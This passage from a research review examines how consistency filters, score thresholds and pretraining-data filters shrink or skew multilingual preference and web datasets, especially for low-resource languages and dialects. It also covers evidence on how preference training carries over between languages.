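The consistency filter kept an item only if the model gave the correct verdict in all three settings, so the verdicts had to match an existing label as well as each other. The three settings are the same for an English item, so it only has to pass one kind of test, while a Korean item has to pass three.

On INCLUDE, a test of regional knowledge, the same model was right 74–76% of the time for six high-resource languages in each of the three settings. For Telugu, Albanian, Malayalam and Nepali, it was right 70% of the time with everything in English but only 50% with everything in the item's language. A filter that requires all three verdicts to be right can't keep a larger share of items than the model's lowest score, so it could keep at most 74% in the first group and 50% in the second. The questions differed between languages, so some of the gap may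 be due to their difficulty.

Anugraha and colleagues later removed items that a smaller model, GPT-OSS-20B, got right five times out of five, because training on them would add little. GPT-OSS-20B was also weaker in the four languages, so this step would probably have the opposite effect and remove fewer of their items.

We can estimate how the two filters together affected the HelpSteer3 items in each resource class. Anugraha and colleagues started with 38,460 items, kept every one that passed both filters, and report the final counts by class. We can work out roughly how many items each class had before filtering from the language shares that Wang and colleagues report.

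| Resource class | Languages | Items before (estimated) | Items kept | Retention rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 (highest) | English, Chinese, French, Spanish, Japanese, German | 35,700 | 15,116 | 42% |
| 4 | Korean, Russian, Portuguese, Italian, Vietnamese, Dutch, Polish | 2,600 | 774 | 30% |
| 3 | Indonesian | 160 | 46 | 29% |

This pattern is consistent with the worry that filtering drops low-resource languages, but resource level may not be the cause. About 86% of the top group is English. If Chinese, French and the other non-English languages in that group also kept 30%, English would have kept about 44%. A gap between English and all other languages could then explain all the figures, with no further decline from Korean to Indonesian. The milder human ratings in the non-English data could also have made the correct label harder to match.

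The final dataset contains 100,000 items in 72 languages, so 53 languages were lost. The 21 languages in the three lowest resource classes have 33 items between them, and most have only one or two. A random cut could have caused much of this loss, as it did in Mitsu. Most of the language diversity came from chatbot users' votes, and only 17% of those items reached the final dataset. A language with three items would lose all of them 57% of the time under a random cut of that size.

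PolyGuardMix didn't add any items in the smallest languages either. It supplied 50,916 of the final items, in 17 languages, none of which are in the three lowest classes. Most of the cut from nearly 3 million PolyGuardMix items came from filtering and deliberately sampling harder items, so the separate effect of requiring consistent verdicts can't be determined from the totals.

### What dataset makers disclose

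The four datasets differ in how much they reveal about the effect of filtering on each language:

| Dataset | Filter | Items before and after | Breakdown by language |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mitsu | Most consistent rankings by GPT-4 | 2,714 before; 2,018, 1,350 or 674 after | Counts before and after each cut |
| HelpSteer3-Preference | Three closest human ratings within 2 points | 40,476 after | Shares of the 13 non-English languages after filtering |
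| MENLO | No agreement filter described | 6,423 in the dataset | About equal numbers in 47 varieties; rater agreement for individual varieties |
| mR3 | Correct AI verdicts in three settings, then removal of easy items | More than 3 million before; 441,199 after filtering; 100,000 after sampling | Final counts by resource class |

Devine's table is the most informative, but it appears only in the May 2024 preprint. He notes in the caption that many low-resource languages have no examples left in some of the cuts. The workshop version, which he published that November, leaves out the table. It reports that the filter improved average chat scores, but not that it removed up to 13 languages. Neither version has counts by language for the earlier steps, when 12 languages seem to have disappeared.

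## What happens when the filter cuts on a score instead of on agreement?

Filtering on a score can skew a dataset toward or away from low-resource languages. Judges and reward models tend to score the same weak answers higher in languages with less text online, so a single cut-off keeps more weak answers in those languages. But when a model writes its own answers in each language, a similar cut-off can discard most of the low-resource ones.

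Many pipelines filter by score. In *FineInstructions* (2026), a small judge model rates instruction–answer pairs from 1 to 5, and the pipeline keeps those that score at least 4. *EuroLLM-9B* (2025), a report on a multilingual model for European languages, describes scoring responses with a reward model called ArmoRM and removing those below a global threshold of 0.08, except where a hard-to-read prompt had distorted the score.

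### The same answers in 23 languages

*Lower-Resource, Higher Scores* tested what a global threshold does when the content is identical across languages. It used 400 answers per language from an English benchmark and its machine translations into 22 other languages. The answers covered chat, hard chat questions, reasoning and safety. Four AI judges scored them from 1 to 5, and four reward models scored them on their own numerical scales.

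The judges' average score was 3.71 in Hindi, 3.25 in English and 3.20 in Italian. The reward models gave their highest average scores in Greek and their lowest in English. Across the 23 languages, the rank correlation between the reward models' scores and a language's share of Common Crawl was −0.81, where −1 would mean that scores always rose as the share fell. Indonesian was an exception, scoring as low as Chinese, which has far more text online.

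The researchers then set a threshold at the median score for each reward model and type of question, and counted how many answers passed in each language. On hard chat questions, the gap between the highest and lowest pass rates among languages averaged 43 percentage points over the four reward models. It averaged 37 points on safety, 34 on ordinary chat and 20 on reasoning. With the reward model Skywork-LLaMA-8B, 23% of the safety answers passed in English and 67% in Ukrainian.

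One of those safety prompts was "Why does free speech lead to hate speech?" The weaker answer accepted the question's premise. It scored −4.51 in English, so the threshold removed it, but its Ukrainian translation scored 3.57 and passed.

Two other judges showed the same pattern, with acceptance gaps of 14–20 points for GPT-4.1-mini and 30–33 points for Qwen3-32B. Both are weaker than GPT-6.1, whose verdicts barely changed between languages when it checked factual answers, so the best current judges may have smaller gaps. *Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (2025) supports this. It tested reward models on answers translated into ten languages, and the better models gave more consistent scores.

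The judges' scores are harder to interpret than the reward models' scores because the judges also received their instructions in each language. Mehrabi and colleagues found that translating the instructions alone can change scores. The reward models received no instructions, yet their scores followed web share more closely than the judges' did. But translation errors could have affected both sets of scores, a risk that Son and colleagues warn of in machine-translated benchmarks.

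The study also covers only languages that it classifies as high- or mid-resource, 23 in all, so we can only guess whether scores would keep rising in languages with much less text, such as Swahili or Yoruba.

### Why accuracy on pairs can't reveal a shift

Developers usually validate a judge or reward model by checking how often it scores the better answer in a pair above the worse one. This test can't detect a change that affects both scores equally. Suppose a reward model adds 2 points to every Ukrainian answer:

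| Pair | English, better answer | English, worse answer | Ukrainian, better answer | Ukrainian, worse answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 3 | 8 | 5 |
| 2 | 5 | 2 | 7 | 4 |
| 3 | 4 | 1 | 6 | 3 |

The reward model ranks all three pairs correctly in both languages, so its accuracy is 100%. But a threshold of 4.5 keeps two of the six English answers and four of the six Ukrainian ones, including the worse answer from one pair.

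Training a reward model on preference pairs doesn't correct the shift either. The loss depends only on the difference between the two answers' scores, so adding 2 points to both scores leaves it unchanged. If every training pair has both answers in one language, the loss doesn't require the model to score English and Ukrainian on the same scale.

A correlation between languages has the same limitation. The EuroLLM-9B developers considered ArmoRM robust on multilingual data because its scores for English and translated examples had a correlation above 0.7. But if three English answers scored 0.06, 0.07 and 0.10, and their translations each scored 0.03 more, the correlation would be 1, and the 0.08 threshold would still keep only one of the English answers and all three translations.

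*Lower-Resource, Higher Scores* found that acceptance differed by up to 34 points even among results with more than 95% accuracy on pairs. This is its clearest evidence that high accuracy doesn't rule out large gaps in acceptance. The abstract's claim that accuracy was above 90% despite the 43-point gap in acceptance is only partly right. Average accuracy on chat and safety ranged from 80% to 91% across the eight evaluators, and the study counted ties as correct. The 43-point gap came from the hard chat questions, for which the paper gives no accuracy figures.

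Direct comparisons between languages don't reliably predict the direction of a score shift. Zhou and colleagues found that Aya-Expanse-32B almost always preferred an English answer to one in the question's own language. But in *Lower-Resource, Higher Scores*, the same model scored answers one at a time, and its average was 4.32 in Hindi and 3.84 in English.

### Higher scores for everything, or only for bad answers?

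This test scored only the worse answer in each pair, so the study can't show whether good answers also get higher scores in lower-resource languages.

Reward models may not shift every score in a language by the same amount. Son and colleagues scored both good and bad answers and found that in lower-resource languages, bad answers scored higher and good ones scored lower. Skywork-LLaMA-8B, one of the reward models they tested, is also in the 23-language study, where its accuracy on chat pairs was 99% in English, 83% in Hindi and 74% in Hebrew. Adding the same amount to every score in a language wouldn't lower accuracy, so a narrower gap between good and bad answers probably explains part of the drop.

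Earlier evidence also doesn't settle the question. Hada, Gumma and colleagues (2023), in *Are Large Language Model-based Evaluators the Solution to Scaling Up Multilingual Evaluation?*, compared GPT-4's scores with 20,000 human judgments in eight languages and found that GPT-4 tended to score too high. This fits with inflated scores for bad answers, but doesn't rule out inflated scores for good ones.

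The difference matters because filters use scores in several ways. *CantoneseLLM v2* (2026) keeps a preference pair only if the two answers' combined scores differ by at least 1.0. *EuroLLM-22B* (2026) generated several answers to each prompt and used a reward model to pick the best. The table shows what each rule would do.

| Rule | If all scores in a language rise equally | If good and bad answers get closer scores |
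|---|---|---|
| Keep answers above a cut-off | Keeps more answers | Can lose good answers and keep bad ones |
| Keep pairs with a large enough score gap | No change | Keeps fewer pairs |
| Keep the best-scoring answer to each prompt | No change | Keeps the same number, but may pick the wrong answer more often |

A rule can also combine a cut-off with a gap, as in the LLM-jp-4 pipeline, which required a top score above 6 and a gap of at least 2 points. More of a language's pairs would pass the first condition if all its scores rose, but fewer would pass the second if the gaps narrowed.

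Replacing scores with comparisons doesn't always help. In *Parameter-Efficient Adaptation of Large Language Models to a Low-Resource Agglutinative Language* (2026), native speakers of Bashkir, a Turkic language spoken in Russia, rated YandexGPT-5-Lite-8B above Mistral-7B. AI judges agreed with that ranking when they scored answers one at a time, but ranked Mistral-7B higher when they compared answers. The comparisons didn't control for length, which may have affected the result.

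### Does uncertainty explain the higher scores?

It may seem odd that weaker knowledge of a language would lead to higher scores. One possible explanation is that a model has a less precise idea of what good text looks like in an unfamiliar language, so it penalises flaws less. *Lower-Resource, Higher Scores* tested this by treating each score as a sum:

score = quality of the content + β × uncertainty + language baseline + noise

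If uncertainty explained the whole difference between languages, β would be positive and the baseline would be the same in every language.

For the reward models, the researchers measured uncertainty by how improbable the text was to the language model underlying each one:

uncertainty = −Σ log P(token, given the prompt and the earlier tokens)

The content was the same in every language, so a higher total should mean that the language was harder for the model. In averages over the four reward models, languages with higher totals also tended to get higher scores, with a rank correlation of 0.81. For individual reward models, the correlation ranged from 0.35 to 0.67, and the lowest could have been due to chance.

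One weakness of the total as a measure of uncertainty is that it rises with the number of tokens. For one reward model's underlying language model, the total was 2.6 times as high in Hebrew as in English, but the average per token was almost the same, so nearly all the difference came from the Hebrew text having more tokens. The researchers argue that dividing by the number of tokens would hide real uncertainty, because models split unfamiliar text into more pieces. But a reward model that simply scored longer sequences higher could produce the same correlation.

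The study's other measures avoid this problem because they don't use token probabilities. For two of the judges, Qwen-2.5-72B and Llama-3.1-70B, the researchers sampled five reasoned judgments of each answer and grouped them by meaning to calculate semantic entropy, which is zero if all five mean the same thing and rises as they diverge. Languages with more disagreement also had higher semantic entropy, with rank correlations of 0.68 for Qwen and 0.65 for Llama.

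This suggests that a score filter and a repeat filter could have opposite effects on the same languages, because those that gain from a score cut-off may be the ones in which repeated judgments agree least. However, semantic entropy measures disagreement in the text of the judgments, not only in the scores. If five judgments gave different reasons for the same score, a filter that compared only the scores would keep the item.

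Two further results show that uncertainty can't explain everything:

- **Language still mattered after accounting for uncertainty.** Adding it to the statistical model significantly improved the predictions in 15 of 16 combinations of reward model and question type. For Skywork-LLaMA-8B on hard chat questions, uncertainty alone explained 1.4% of the variation in scores, and uncertainty and language together explained 20.5%.
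- **Uncertainty had no consistent effect within a language.** If it raised scores, the answers that a model found most improbable should have scored highest among, say, the Greek answers. On hard chat questions, this was true in all 23 languages for one reward model, but the reverse was true in all 23 for another.

The study also didn't vary a model's uncertainty to see whether its scores changed. Uncertainty may contribute to the higher scores, but other properties of a language, such as how it appeared in the training data, could influence both the uncertainty and the scores.

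### A filter that kept fewer low-resource responses

*The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* used a score filter that had the opposite effect. The researchers asked Qwen3-32B to play 30 roles, such as a doctor, a soldier or a hacker, and answer 50 questions in 31 languages. GPT-4.1-mini scored each response from 0 to 3 for how fully Qwen played the role, and the researchers kept only responses that scored 3.

 

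The filter kept 82% of responses in high-resource languages, 68% in medium-resource and 38% in low-resource. The low-resource group included Swahili, Burmese, Telugu and Javanese, which have less text online than the languages in the 23-language study. If each language started with the same number of responses, the low-resource share of the non-English data would have fallen from 30% to about 18%.

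Qwen wrote different responses in each language, so these figures don't show that the judge was harsher in low-resource languages. Qwen may have dropped out of character more often in Burmese, or GPT-4.1-mini may have failed to recognise good role-playing there. Scoring translations of the same responses would help separate the two effects.

Some evidence suggests that the responses themselves differed. GPT-4.1-mini gave higher scores in lower-resource languages when the content was the same, although it was rating quality rather than role-playing. The difference between Qwen's internal activity during role-play and during ordinary replies was also smaller in lower-resource languages, even when the researchers included every response regardless of its score.

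That re-run also tested whether the filter had distorted the study's main findings. The correlation between a language's web share and the size of this difference was 0.904 with the filter and 0.908 without it. The correlation between web share and how closely the direction of the difference matched English was 0.774 with and without it.

The filter's uneven losses therefore didn't create the main pattern. But the correlations reflect the order of the languages, so results for individual languages could still have changed. The study also averaged the responses instead of training a model on them, and an average can stay much the same after losing more than half its data. A model trained on the remaining responses might change more.

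### Combining a score cut with a consistency cut

Some pipelines filter on both scores and agreement. At one step, the pipeline in *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) keeps some preference pairs without further checks if a reward model is confident enough about them. At another, it keeps a pair only if one reward model agrees with its label and either AI judges or a second reward model also agree.

The combined effect on a language depends on whether the two filters skew the data in the same direction. For a rough estimate, suppose the filters act independently and the consistency filter keeps 82% of high-resource items and 58% of lower-resource ones, as in the earlier example with two matching verdicts. The first two rows below use score-filter rates from the Ukrainian example and the role-playing study, and the third is hypothetical.

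| Score filter | High-resource, score cut only | Lower-resource, score cut only | High-resource, both cuts | Lower-resource, both cuts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Higher scores for the same weak answers | 23% | 67% | 19% | 39% |
| Fewer top-scoring responses | 82% | 38% | 67% | 22% |
| Opposite skews that cancel out | 50% | 71% | 41% | 41% |

In the first row, the consistency filter removes some of the extra lower-resource data, but the lower-resource language still keeps about twice as large a share of its data as the high-resource one. In the second row, the losses compound, and the lower-resource language keeps only about a third as large a share as the high-resource one.

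The filters may not be independent. In the uncertainty test, repeated judgments tended to disagree slightly more on answers with higher scores. If that holds for other data, the two filters together would keep somewhat less than the table shows.

The problem in the third row would be the hardest to notice. Both languages keep 41% of their data, so the filters would appear to treat them equally. But the score filter may have let through more bad answers in the lower-resource language, while the consistency filter discarded more good ones. To find out, developers would need people who know the language to check samples of both the kept and discarded data.

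## What do audits of pretraining-data filters show, and does it carry over?

Audits of pretraining filters show that a rule that doesn't mention a group can still remove far more of that group's text than average, and that this loss can't be seen in overall figures. They also show that much of the text labelled as being in a low-resource language is unusable, so removing most of it can be right. Only some of these findings carry over to consistency filters, which discard a preference pair because verdicts on it conflict, not because its text scores badly.

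In pretraining, a model learns to predict text, mostly from the web, before developers train it on preference pairs. Web archives contain a lot of spam and broken text, so developers clean them with word lists, rules about length and punctuation, language detectors, and classifiers that score quality. Researchers have audited these filters much more than preference filters, partly because some pretraining corpora are public in both filtered and unfiltered form, whereas HelpSteer3, for example, contains only the preference pairs that passed filtering.

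### Varieties of English

The best-known audits, from 2021 to 2025, cover English. In *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021) studied C4, a widely used corpus built from Common Crawl. To remove offensive text, C4's makers had dropped every page containing a word on a blocklist originally made to filter a search engine's suggestions. Dodge and colleagues sorted the pages by variety of English, using a classifier based on 60 million tweets. The blocklist had removed 42% of the pages in African American Language, a variety that many Black Americans use, and 32% of those in Hispanic-aligned English, but only 6.2% of those in White-aligned English.

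Many of the removed pages weren't obviously offensive. In a sample of 100,000 of them, only 31% belonged to clusters of mostly sexual pages. Other clusters were about medicine, science, law or politics.

In *Data Caricatures*, Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025) reexamined C4 with the same classifier. Their counts imply that the blocklist removed 37% of the pages classified as African American Language, compared with 8% of all pages. A developer who saw only the overall removal rate would have no reason to suspect this disparity.

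However, the classifier is unreliable. Three annotators who speak African American Language found features of the language in only 23–45% of the C4 pages the classifier had flagged, and the share was lowest where the classifier's confidence was highest. Many of the other pages were lists of search terms or rappers' names. The true loss could therefore be higher or lower than either audit suggests. But every grammatical feature that a different classifier detects, such as the missing "is" in "he running", was also rarer after filtering, so the skew is probably real.

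Deas and colleagues then tested 16 newer filters, and 13 were more likely to remove African American Language than the mainstream English associated with White Americans. This is weaker evidence than it appears, because the test used pages to which the original classifier gave a probability of at least 0.8. In C4, the annotators found the fewest genuine examples in that range. Most filters also scored transcripts of natural conversation higher than tweets or hip-hop lyrics, even though all three were in African American Language.

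### What quality classifiers reward

A quality classifier learns from examples of good text, so the choice of examples affects whose writing it keeps. In *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?*, Gururangan, Card and colleagues (2022) rebuilt the classifier OpenAI used to filter data for GPT-3. The classifier learns to distinguish Wikipedia, books and web pages popular on Reddit from random Common Crawl pages. They ran it on 910,000 articles from 1,410 US high-school newspapers, and articles from schools in wealthier, more urban and better-educated areas scored higher.

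Each effect was modest when the researchers held the others constant. Doubling local home values was associated with a rise of 1 percentage point in a school's average score, and going from a fully urban to a fully rural county was associated with a fall of about 7 points. Together, the school and area characteristics explained 14% of the variation between schools. Topic had larger effects, with opinion pieces about Donald Trump and the presidential election scoring about 35 points higher than those about food.

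The scores also tracked other kinds of quality poorly. Articles from reliable and unreliable news outlets scored about the same, and the prompt for an English-exam essay predicted the essay's score far better than the examiner's grade did. Newer classifiers for educational text may have a similar weakness. *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?* (2026) reports that rewording a page in the style of Wikipedia can raise its score enough to pass the filter.

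*AboutMe* (Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues, 2024) tested ten filters, six for quality and four for detecting English, on 10.3 million English-language websites. It used each site's "about" page to work out who had made the site and where. The study kept or removed a page from each site according to its score, then compared the results across groups.

Pages from Asia tended to get low scores. Gopher, a set of rules about length, repetition and common words, removed 31% of pages from East Asia and 26% of those from Northern Europe. CLD2, a language detector, removed East Asian pages 2.4 times as often as Northern European ones, though it removed only 5.2% of pages overall. Subject matter explained some of the difference, since 29% of East Asian sites were in a low-scoring group about products and equipment. But Asian pages still scored lowest on all four detectors when the researchers controlled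 for topic and length. Some detectors mistook names of people, places and products for another language, and some pages did mix English with another language, such as Chinese.

The researchers expected organisations to have more polished websites and lose fewer pages than individuals, but Gopher removed 28.3% of organisations' pages and 25.9% of individuals'. Also contrary to their expectations, they found no significant relationship between a country's scores and its gross domestic product. A filter's skew therefore doesn't always follow wealth or status.

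A filter can affect one group the most and still remove little of that group's text. *What Are They Filtering Out?* (2025) found that filters for harmful content affected mentions of women the most, but that the classifier-based filters removed less than 1% of all sentences.

### Newer audits in other languages

Results from recent work on other languages are more mixed. *Jais 3* (2026), a report on an Arabic-focused model, shows that the default filter rules would have removed 33.8% of a collection of diacritised Arabic, which includes vowel marks that writers normally leave out. After the developers switched off nine rules, including one about the number of sentences, the filter removed only 0.27%.

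This loss probably occurred because the rules were written for ordinary prose. The Arabic language alone doesn't explain it, since the default rules removed almost none of another collection of Arabic documents but would have removed 66.3% of a set of search records that included reasoning in English. An average for all Arabic text could have hidden the loss, as an average for all English text hid the losses in C4.

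Filters also keep text they should remove. *Can an Agent Debug a Web Corpus?* (Šuppa, Vykopal and Kopčan, 2026) audited the 26.5 million Slovak documents in *FineWeb2* (2025), a web corpus in over a thousand languages. An AI agent searched for suspicious groups of documents, and a native speaker checked samples without knowing which group they came from.

The largest group was a network of machine-generated pages that made up 5.3% of the documents and 12.3% of the words. The speaker judged 14 of 19 sampled pages from it to be defective, compared with 2 of 25 chosen at random from the whole corpus. About 87% of the network's pages would have passed stricter thresholds. The agent also found Czech pages labelled as Slovak. A high retention rate therefore doesn't prove that a language's data is good. The quality of the retained data can also vary between languages, as *Judging Quality Across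 Languages* (2025) found when it scored FineWeb2's documents.

There is also evidence that a standard learned from English can work in other languages. In *Adapting English Quality Classifiers for Multilingual LLM Pretraining Data Selection*, Sabolčec, Messmer and colleagues (2026) used an AI model to translate web pages from 100 languages into English. They scored the translations with existing English classifiers and trained a new classifier to predict those scores from the original text. They kept the top 10% of pages in each language and trained models on those pages.

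On a test of cultural knowledge, a model trained on these pages scored 61.6%, compared with 61.4% for one whose data came from a classifier trained on examples of good text in many languages. When the adapted classifier had seen only English, the score was 59.3%. The detailed results cover China, Japan, France and Brazil, so they don't rule out harm in languages such as Yoruba. Still, it seems too strong to say that any filter derived from English must damage other languages.

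Sabolčec and colleagues also found that the classifier gave lower scores in languages it hadn't trained on, although it could still tell encyclopedia-style text from ordinary web pages. *Lower-Resource, Higher Scores* found the opposite pattern in reward models, which scored the same weak answers higher in languages with less text online. Developers therefore have to measure which way each model's scores shift.

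### When removing most of a language is right

A low retention rate is less worrying when most of the original text is unusable. In *Quality at a Glance*, Kreutzer, Caswell and colleagues (2021) audited 205 language corpora from five public datasets by hand, checking 100 random samples from each corpus. The lower-resource corpora in particular often contained the wrong language, low-quality sentences or no usable text. Publishing such data can make a dataset look more multilingual than it is, which Kreutzer and colleagues call "representation washing".

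A recent audit of Lombard, a language of northern Italy and southern Switzerland, suggests this is still a problem. In *Chi nas dal soch el sent de legn*, Signoroni and Rychlý (2026) had a native speaker check 100 examples from each available corpus. The table shows some of the results.

| Corpus | Size | Usable | Main problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| NLLB (paired with English) | 8.7 million | 1% | Wrong language, wrong translation or no language at all |
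| HPLT 3.0 | 1.6 million | 12% | Related languages such as Romansh and Ladin |
| CulturaX | 4,793 | 7% | Boilerplate, mostly bot-written Wikipedia entries |
| Glot500 | 342,156 | 45% | Wrong language and boilerplate |

A filter that removed 88% of the Lombard data in HPLT would be working correctly if that data was unusable. But clean data can still leave out some of a language's writers. In one hand-curated dataset of Lombard and English sentences, 99% of the sample was usable, but none of it followed Eastern Lombard spelling conventions. Checking only whether the data was Lombard would have missed this.

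For *MADLAD-400*, Kudugunta, Caswell and colleagues (2023) collected web text in 498 languages and looked at 20 documents in each. After this audit, they left out 79 languages, mainly because most of the text was noise or because there were 20 documents or fewer. They also noted large amounts of Bible text in 141 of the original 498.

The cleaned version keeps about 56% of all the text, but only about a quarter of the text in a typical language from the lower-resource half. The audit suggests that much of this difference comes from the filters removing noise rather than discriminating against small languages, though Kudugunta and colleagues didn't speak most of the languages and couldn't have spotted every mistake.

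Some filters also flagged harmless text. When the team applied toxicity word lists to translated text, the lists flagged more than 3% of documents in each of 40 languages. In most of these languages, the flagged sentences contained harmless words that looked like toxic ones, and some lists included words for "mercy" and "purity". The team judged the lists unusable in most cases.

Language detectors cause many of these problems. In *CommonLID*, Ortiz Suarez, Burchell and colleagues (2026) asked native speakers to label web text in 109 language varieties, then tested eight detectors on it. They measured F1, a score out of 100 that falls when a detector misses text in a language or labels other text as that language. GlotLID, which covered the most varieties, averaged 96.5 on clean, professionally translated text but 68.6 on the web text, counting only the varieties it covers. Chat data could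 have the same problem. If a detector assigns the language labels, a language with one or two prompts may appear in the data only because those prompts were mislabeled. In that case, a filter that removes them loses no data in that language.

Strict filtering can also be worthwhile even when it removes usable text. *Repetition over Diversity* (2026) found that, for German, training repeatedly on a small, strictly filtered set worked better than training once on a larger, less filtered one. But German has plenty of text to choose from, and the study didn't test other languages.

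### How far the comparison holds

The two kinds of filter differ in what they examine:

| | Pretraining quality filter | Consistency filter |
|---|---|---|
| What it examines | One document | Several verdicts on two answers |
| Why it drops an item | A low score or a broken rule | Conflicting verdicts |
| Effect of marking down a whole language | Removes more of that language | None, if both answers lose the same amount |
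| Effect of a wide quality gap between answers | Does not apply | Keeps more pairs |
| What can slip through | Spam that satisfies the rules | A wrong label that the judge repeats |

Pretraining filters and consistency filters both usually depend on models trained mostly on text in well-resourced languages. A pretraining classifier that gives unfamiliar writing low scores removes it directly, but a judge that lowers the scores of both answers in a pair equally still prefers the same answer. The audit findings about dialects and regions therefore apply more directly to score cut-offs on preference data than to consistency filters.

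Bias against a language variety can still get into the labels. Suppose one answer uses Eastern Lombard spelling and the other Western, and the judge always picks the Western one because its training data had more Western spelling. The filter would keep all of these pairs, and a model trained on them would learn to avoid Eastern spelling. Counting dropped pairs would not detect this harm.

A judge's verdicts may also be noisier in an unfamiliar language, but a wide quality gap between the answers can outweigh the noise, as may have happened with Mitsu's Greek prompts. Pretraining filters have no equivalent of this gap, so if one removes more of a language, that is only weak evidence that a consistency filter will too.

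As with pretraining data, a filter can be right to discard most of a set of preference pairs, but for different reasons. If a consistency filter dropped 88% of a set of Lombard pairs, the text might be in the wrong language, the answers in each pair might be equally good, or the judge might not understand Lombard. Only in the last case would the filter lose many useful pairs. A Lombard speaker could tell which explanation is right by checking a sample of the discarded pairs.

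The warning about overall figures applies fully to both kinds of filter. The consequences of a loss may differ, though, because preference datasets are much smaller. C4 lost 37% of the pages classified as African American Language and still had about 280,000 of them, while a preference dataset with only two prompts in a language can lose both.

Pretraining filters could also affect consistency filters indirectly. Judges learn languages mainly in pretraining, so removing usable text in a language could make judges worse at understanding it and their judgments less consistent. None of these audits tested this.

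The pretraining filter most similar to a consistency filter is in *Mix, MinHash, and Match* (2025), which treats agreement between existing web corpora as a sign of quality. Suppose such a filter keeps only documents found in at least two corpora, and each corpus independently contains 30% of the good documents in a language. The filter would keep 66% of the distinct good documents found for a language covered by six corpora, but only 18% for a language covered by two, even if the documents were equally good.

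Preference data could have the same problem when a filter requires two judges to agree. A panel may have many capable judges for English, but if only one reliably returns a valid verdict in Yoruba, most Yoruba pairs will never get the second verdict they need.

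## Does a model behave worse in a language when its preference data is removed?

Removing a language's preference pairs probably makes a model somewhat worse in that language, but often by less than the amount of data removed would suggest, because much of what the model learns from pairs in other languages carries over. This transfer is weakest for the languages in which models are least proficient, although adding data in those languages didn't help one older model much either. No published study appears to have trained models with and without the low-resource pairs that a consistency filter removes and compared them in those languages.

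### Preference training that carries over

The main evidence for carry-over between languages is from 2024 and comes from models much weaker than today's. In *RLHF Can Speak Many Languages*, Dang, Kreutzer and colleagues (2024) varied the number of languages in the preference data. They started with Aya 23 8B, a 23-language model that had no preference training. They translated about 50,000 English prompts into the other 22 languages, collected two answers to each prompt, and used a reward model to label the better one.

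Three of their training sets had 50,000 prompts each. One was all English, one had 10,000 prompts each in English, Vietnamese, German, Turkish and Portuguese, and one had about 2,200 in each of the 23 languages. A fourth set had 10,000 in each of the 23 languages. They trained the model with DPO and with RLOO, a form of reinforcement learning.

GPT-4-Turbo then compared the trained model's answers with the original model's. It could declare a tie, so the table gives the percentage of wins minus the percentage of losses. "Left out" means languages with no prompts in the training set.

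| Training set | DPO, all 23 languages | DPO, left out | RLOO, all 23 languages | RLOO, left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English only | 2.7 | 2.0 | 7.5 | 7.3 |
| 5 languages | 4.7 | 3.8 | 18.6 | 19.4 |
| 23 languages, same total | 9.9 | – | 16.0 | – |
| 23 languages, 230,000 prompts | 11.2 | – | 16.4 | – |

With DPO, training on five languages instead of all 23 cut the average gain from 9.9 to 4.7 points. With RLOO, the five-language set did slightly better than the 23-language one. The RLOO figures also imply that Vietnamese, German, Turkish and Portuguese, which were in the five-language set, gained about 13 points on average, while the 18 languages left out gained 19. So under RLOO, there is no sign that a language needed its own prompts to improve.

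However, the reward model was the same in every run. If developers train their reward model on filtered pairs, it could also get worse in the languages that lose data. The 18 languages were missing only from the preference data, since Aya's makers had already trained it on all of them. Swahili and Yoruba weren't among the 23 languages.

Wu, Balashankar and colleagues (2024), in *Reuse Your Rewards*, tested whether a reward model needs preference data in the language it scores. They trained reward models on human judgments in one language and used them to improve a model's answers in another. The tests covered summaries in German, English, Spanish, Russian, Turkish and Vietnamese, and chat in English, Spanish and Russian. In the best cases, people preferred the improved model's answers more than 70% of the time, where 50% means no improvement.

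A reward model trained in another language sometimes worked better than one trained in the language the model was writing in. Wu and colleagues suggest that this is because a Spanish reward model may score certain Spanish words too highly, which a model writing in Spanish can learn to overuse. An English reward model is less likely to have this bias.

They also tried translating the judgments and training a reward model on the translations. When used to pick the best of several summaries, this reward model did slightly worse than the original one applied directly, with an average win rate of 57.5% compared with 58.8%. But the model that wrote the summaries had already been trained on examples written in its own language. Replacing those examples with translations made it substantially worse, partly because the translations differed in style.

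### Why English training can change other languages

Li, Yong and Bach (2024) offer an explanation for the carry-over in *Preference Tuning For Toxicity Mitigation Generalizes Across Languages*. They used DPO to train several models on 24,576 English pairs, each with a toxic and a non-toxic continuation of the same text. They gave the models toxic prompts in 17 languages and sampled 25 continuations of each. For mGPT, a small multilingual model, the chance that at least one of the 25 was toxic fell from 46.8% to 3.9%. For Llama 3 8B, with less than 2% of its parameters trained, it fell from 64.2% to 20.1%.

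In mGPT, they found 36 neurons that contributed to toxic text, some of which promoted toxic words in several languages at once. Turning these neurons down by hand, without any training, reduced average toxicity across the 17 languages from 0.175 to 0.032 on a scale from 0 to 1. The English training had also reduced their activity. English pairs can therefore change a model's behaviour in Spanish if the model uses the same neurons for both languages.

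This explanation predicts less carry-over in languages that the model represents differently from English, and Li and colleagues found this pattern. Toxicity fell least in Hindi, Korean, Arabic and Czech, which had the least pretraining text of the 17 languages. It fell more in languages where the model represented sentences more like their English translations, with a correlation of 0.73. The tool that scored toxicity covered only high- and mid-resource languages, so the drop could be even smaller in Swahili.

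According to *Taiwan Safety Benchmark and Breeze Guard* (2026), Neplenbroek and colleagues found that English training against bias and toxicity carried over only partly to other languages and often made text in those languages worse.

### Adding data doesn't always close the gap

A language usually gains more from its own data than from another language's, at least when models are trained on example responses rather than preference data. In *English is Not All You Need*, Dhaliwal, Chaurasia and colleagues (2026) trained models on example answers to maths problems and example calls to software tools. They did 220 training runs, each with the same number of examples from every language it included.

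Adding a second language to English training data raised accuracy in that language by a median of 9.3 percentage points on tool calls and 8.4 on maths. In languages still missing from the data, accuracy rose by only 3.4 and 1.6 points. Adding more languages generally helped the missing ones further, but less so if they were low-resource and very different from the languages in the data. The training data were not preference pairs, so the gains may differ in size for preference training.

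But a model can behave differently across languages even when it has equal preference data in each. Shen, Tan and colleagues (2024), in *The Language Barrier*, translated an English preference dataset so that it covered five high-resource languages and five low-resource ones (Hausa, Igbo, Kamba, Urdu and Halh Mongolian). They trained Llama 2 7B on example answers, then used reinforcement learning with a reward model trained on the translated pairs. The table shows, for harmful requests, the share of relevant answers that were harmful.

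| Model | High-resource | Low-resource |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 77.4% | 80.4% |
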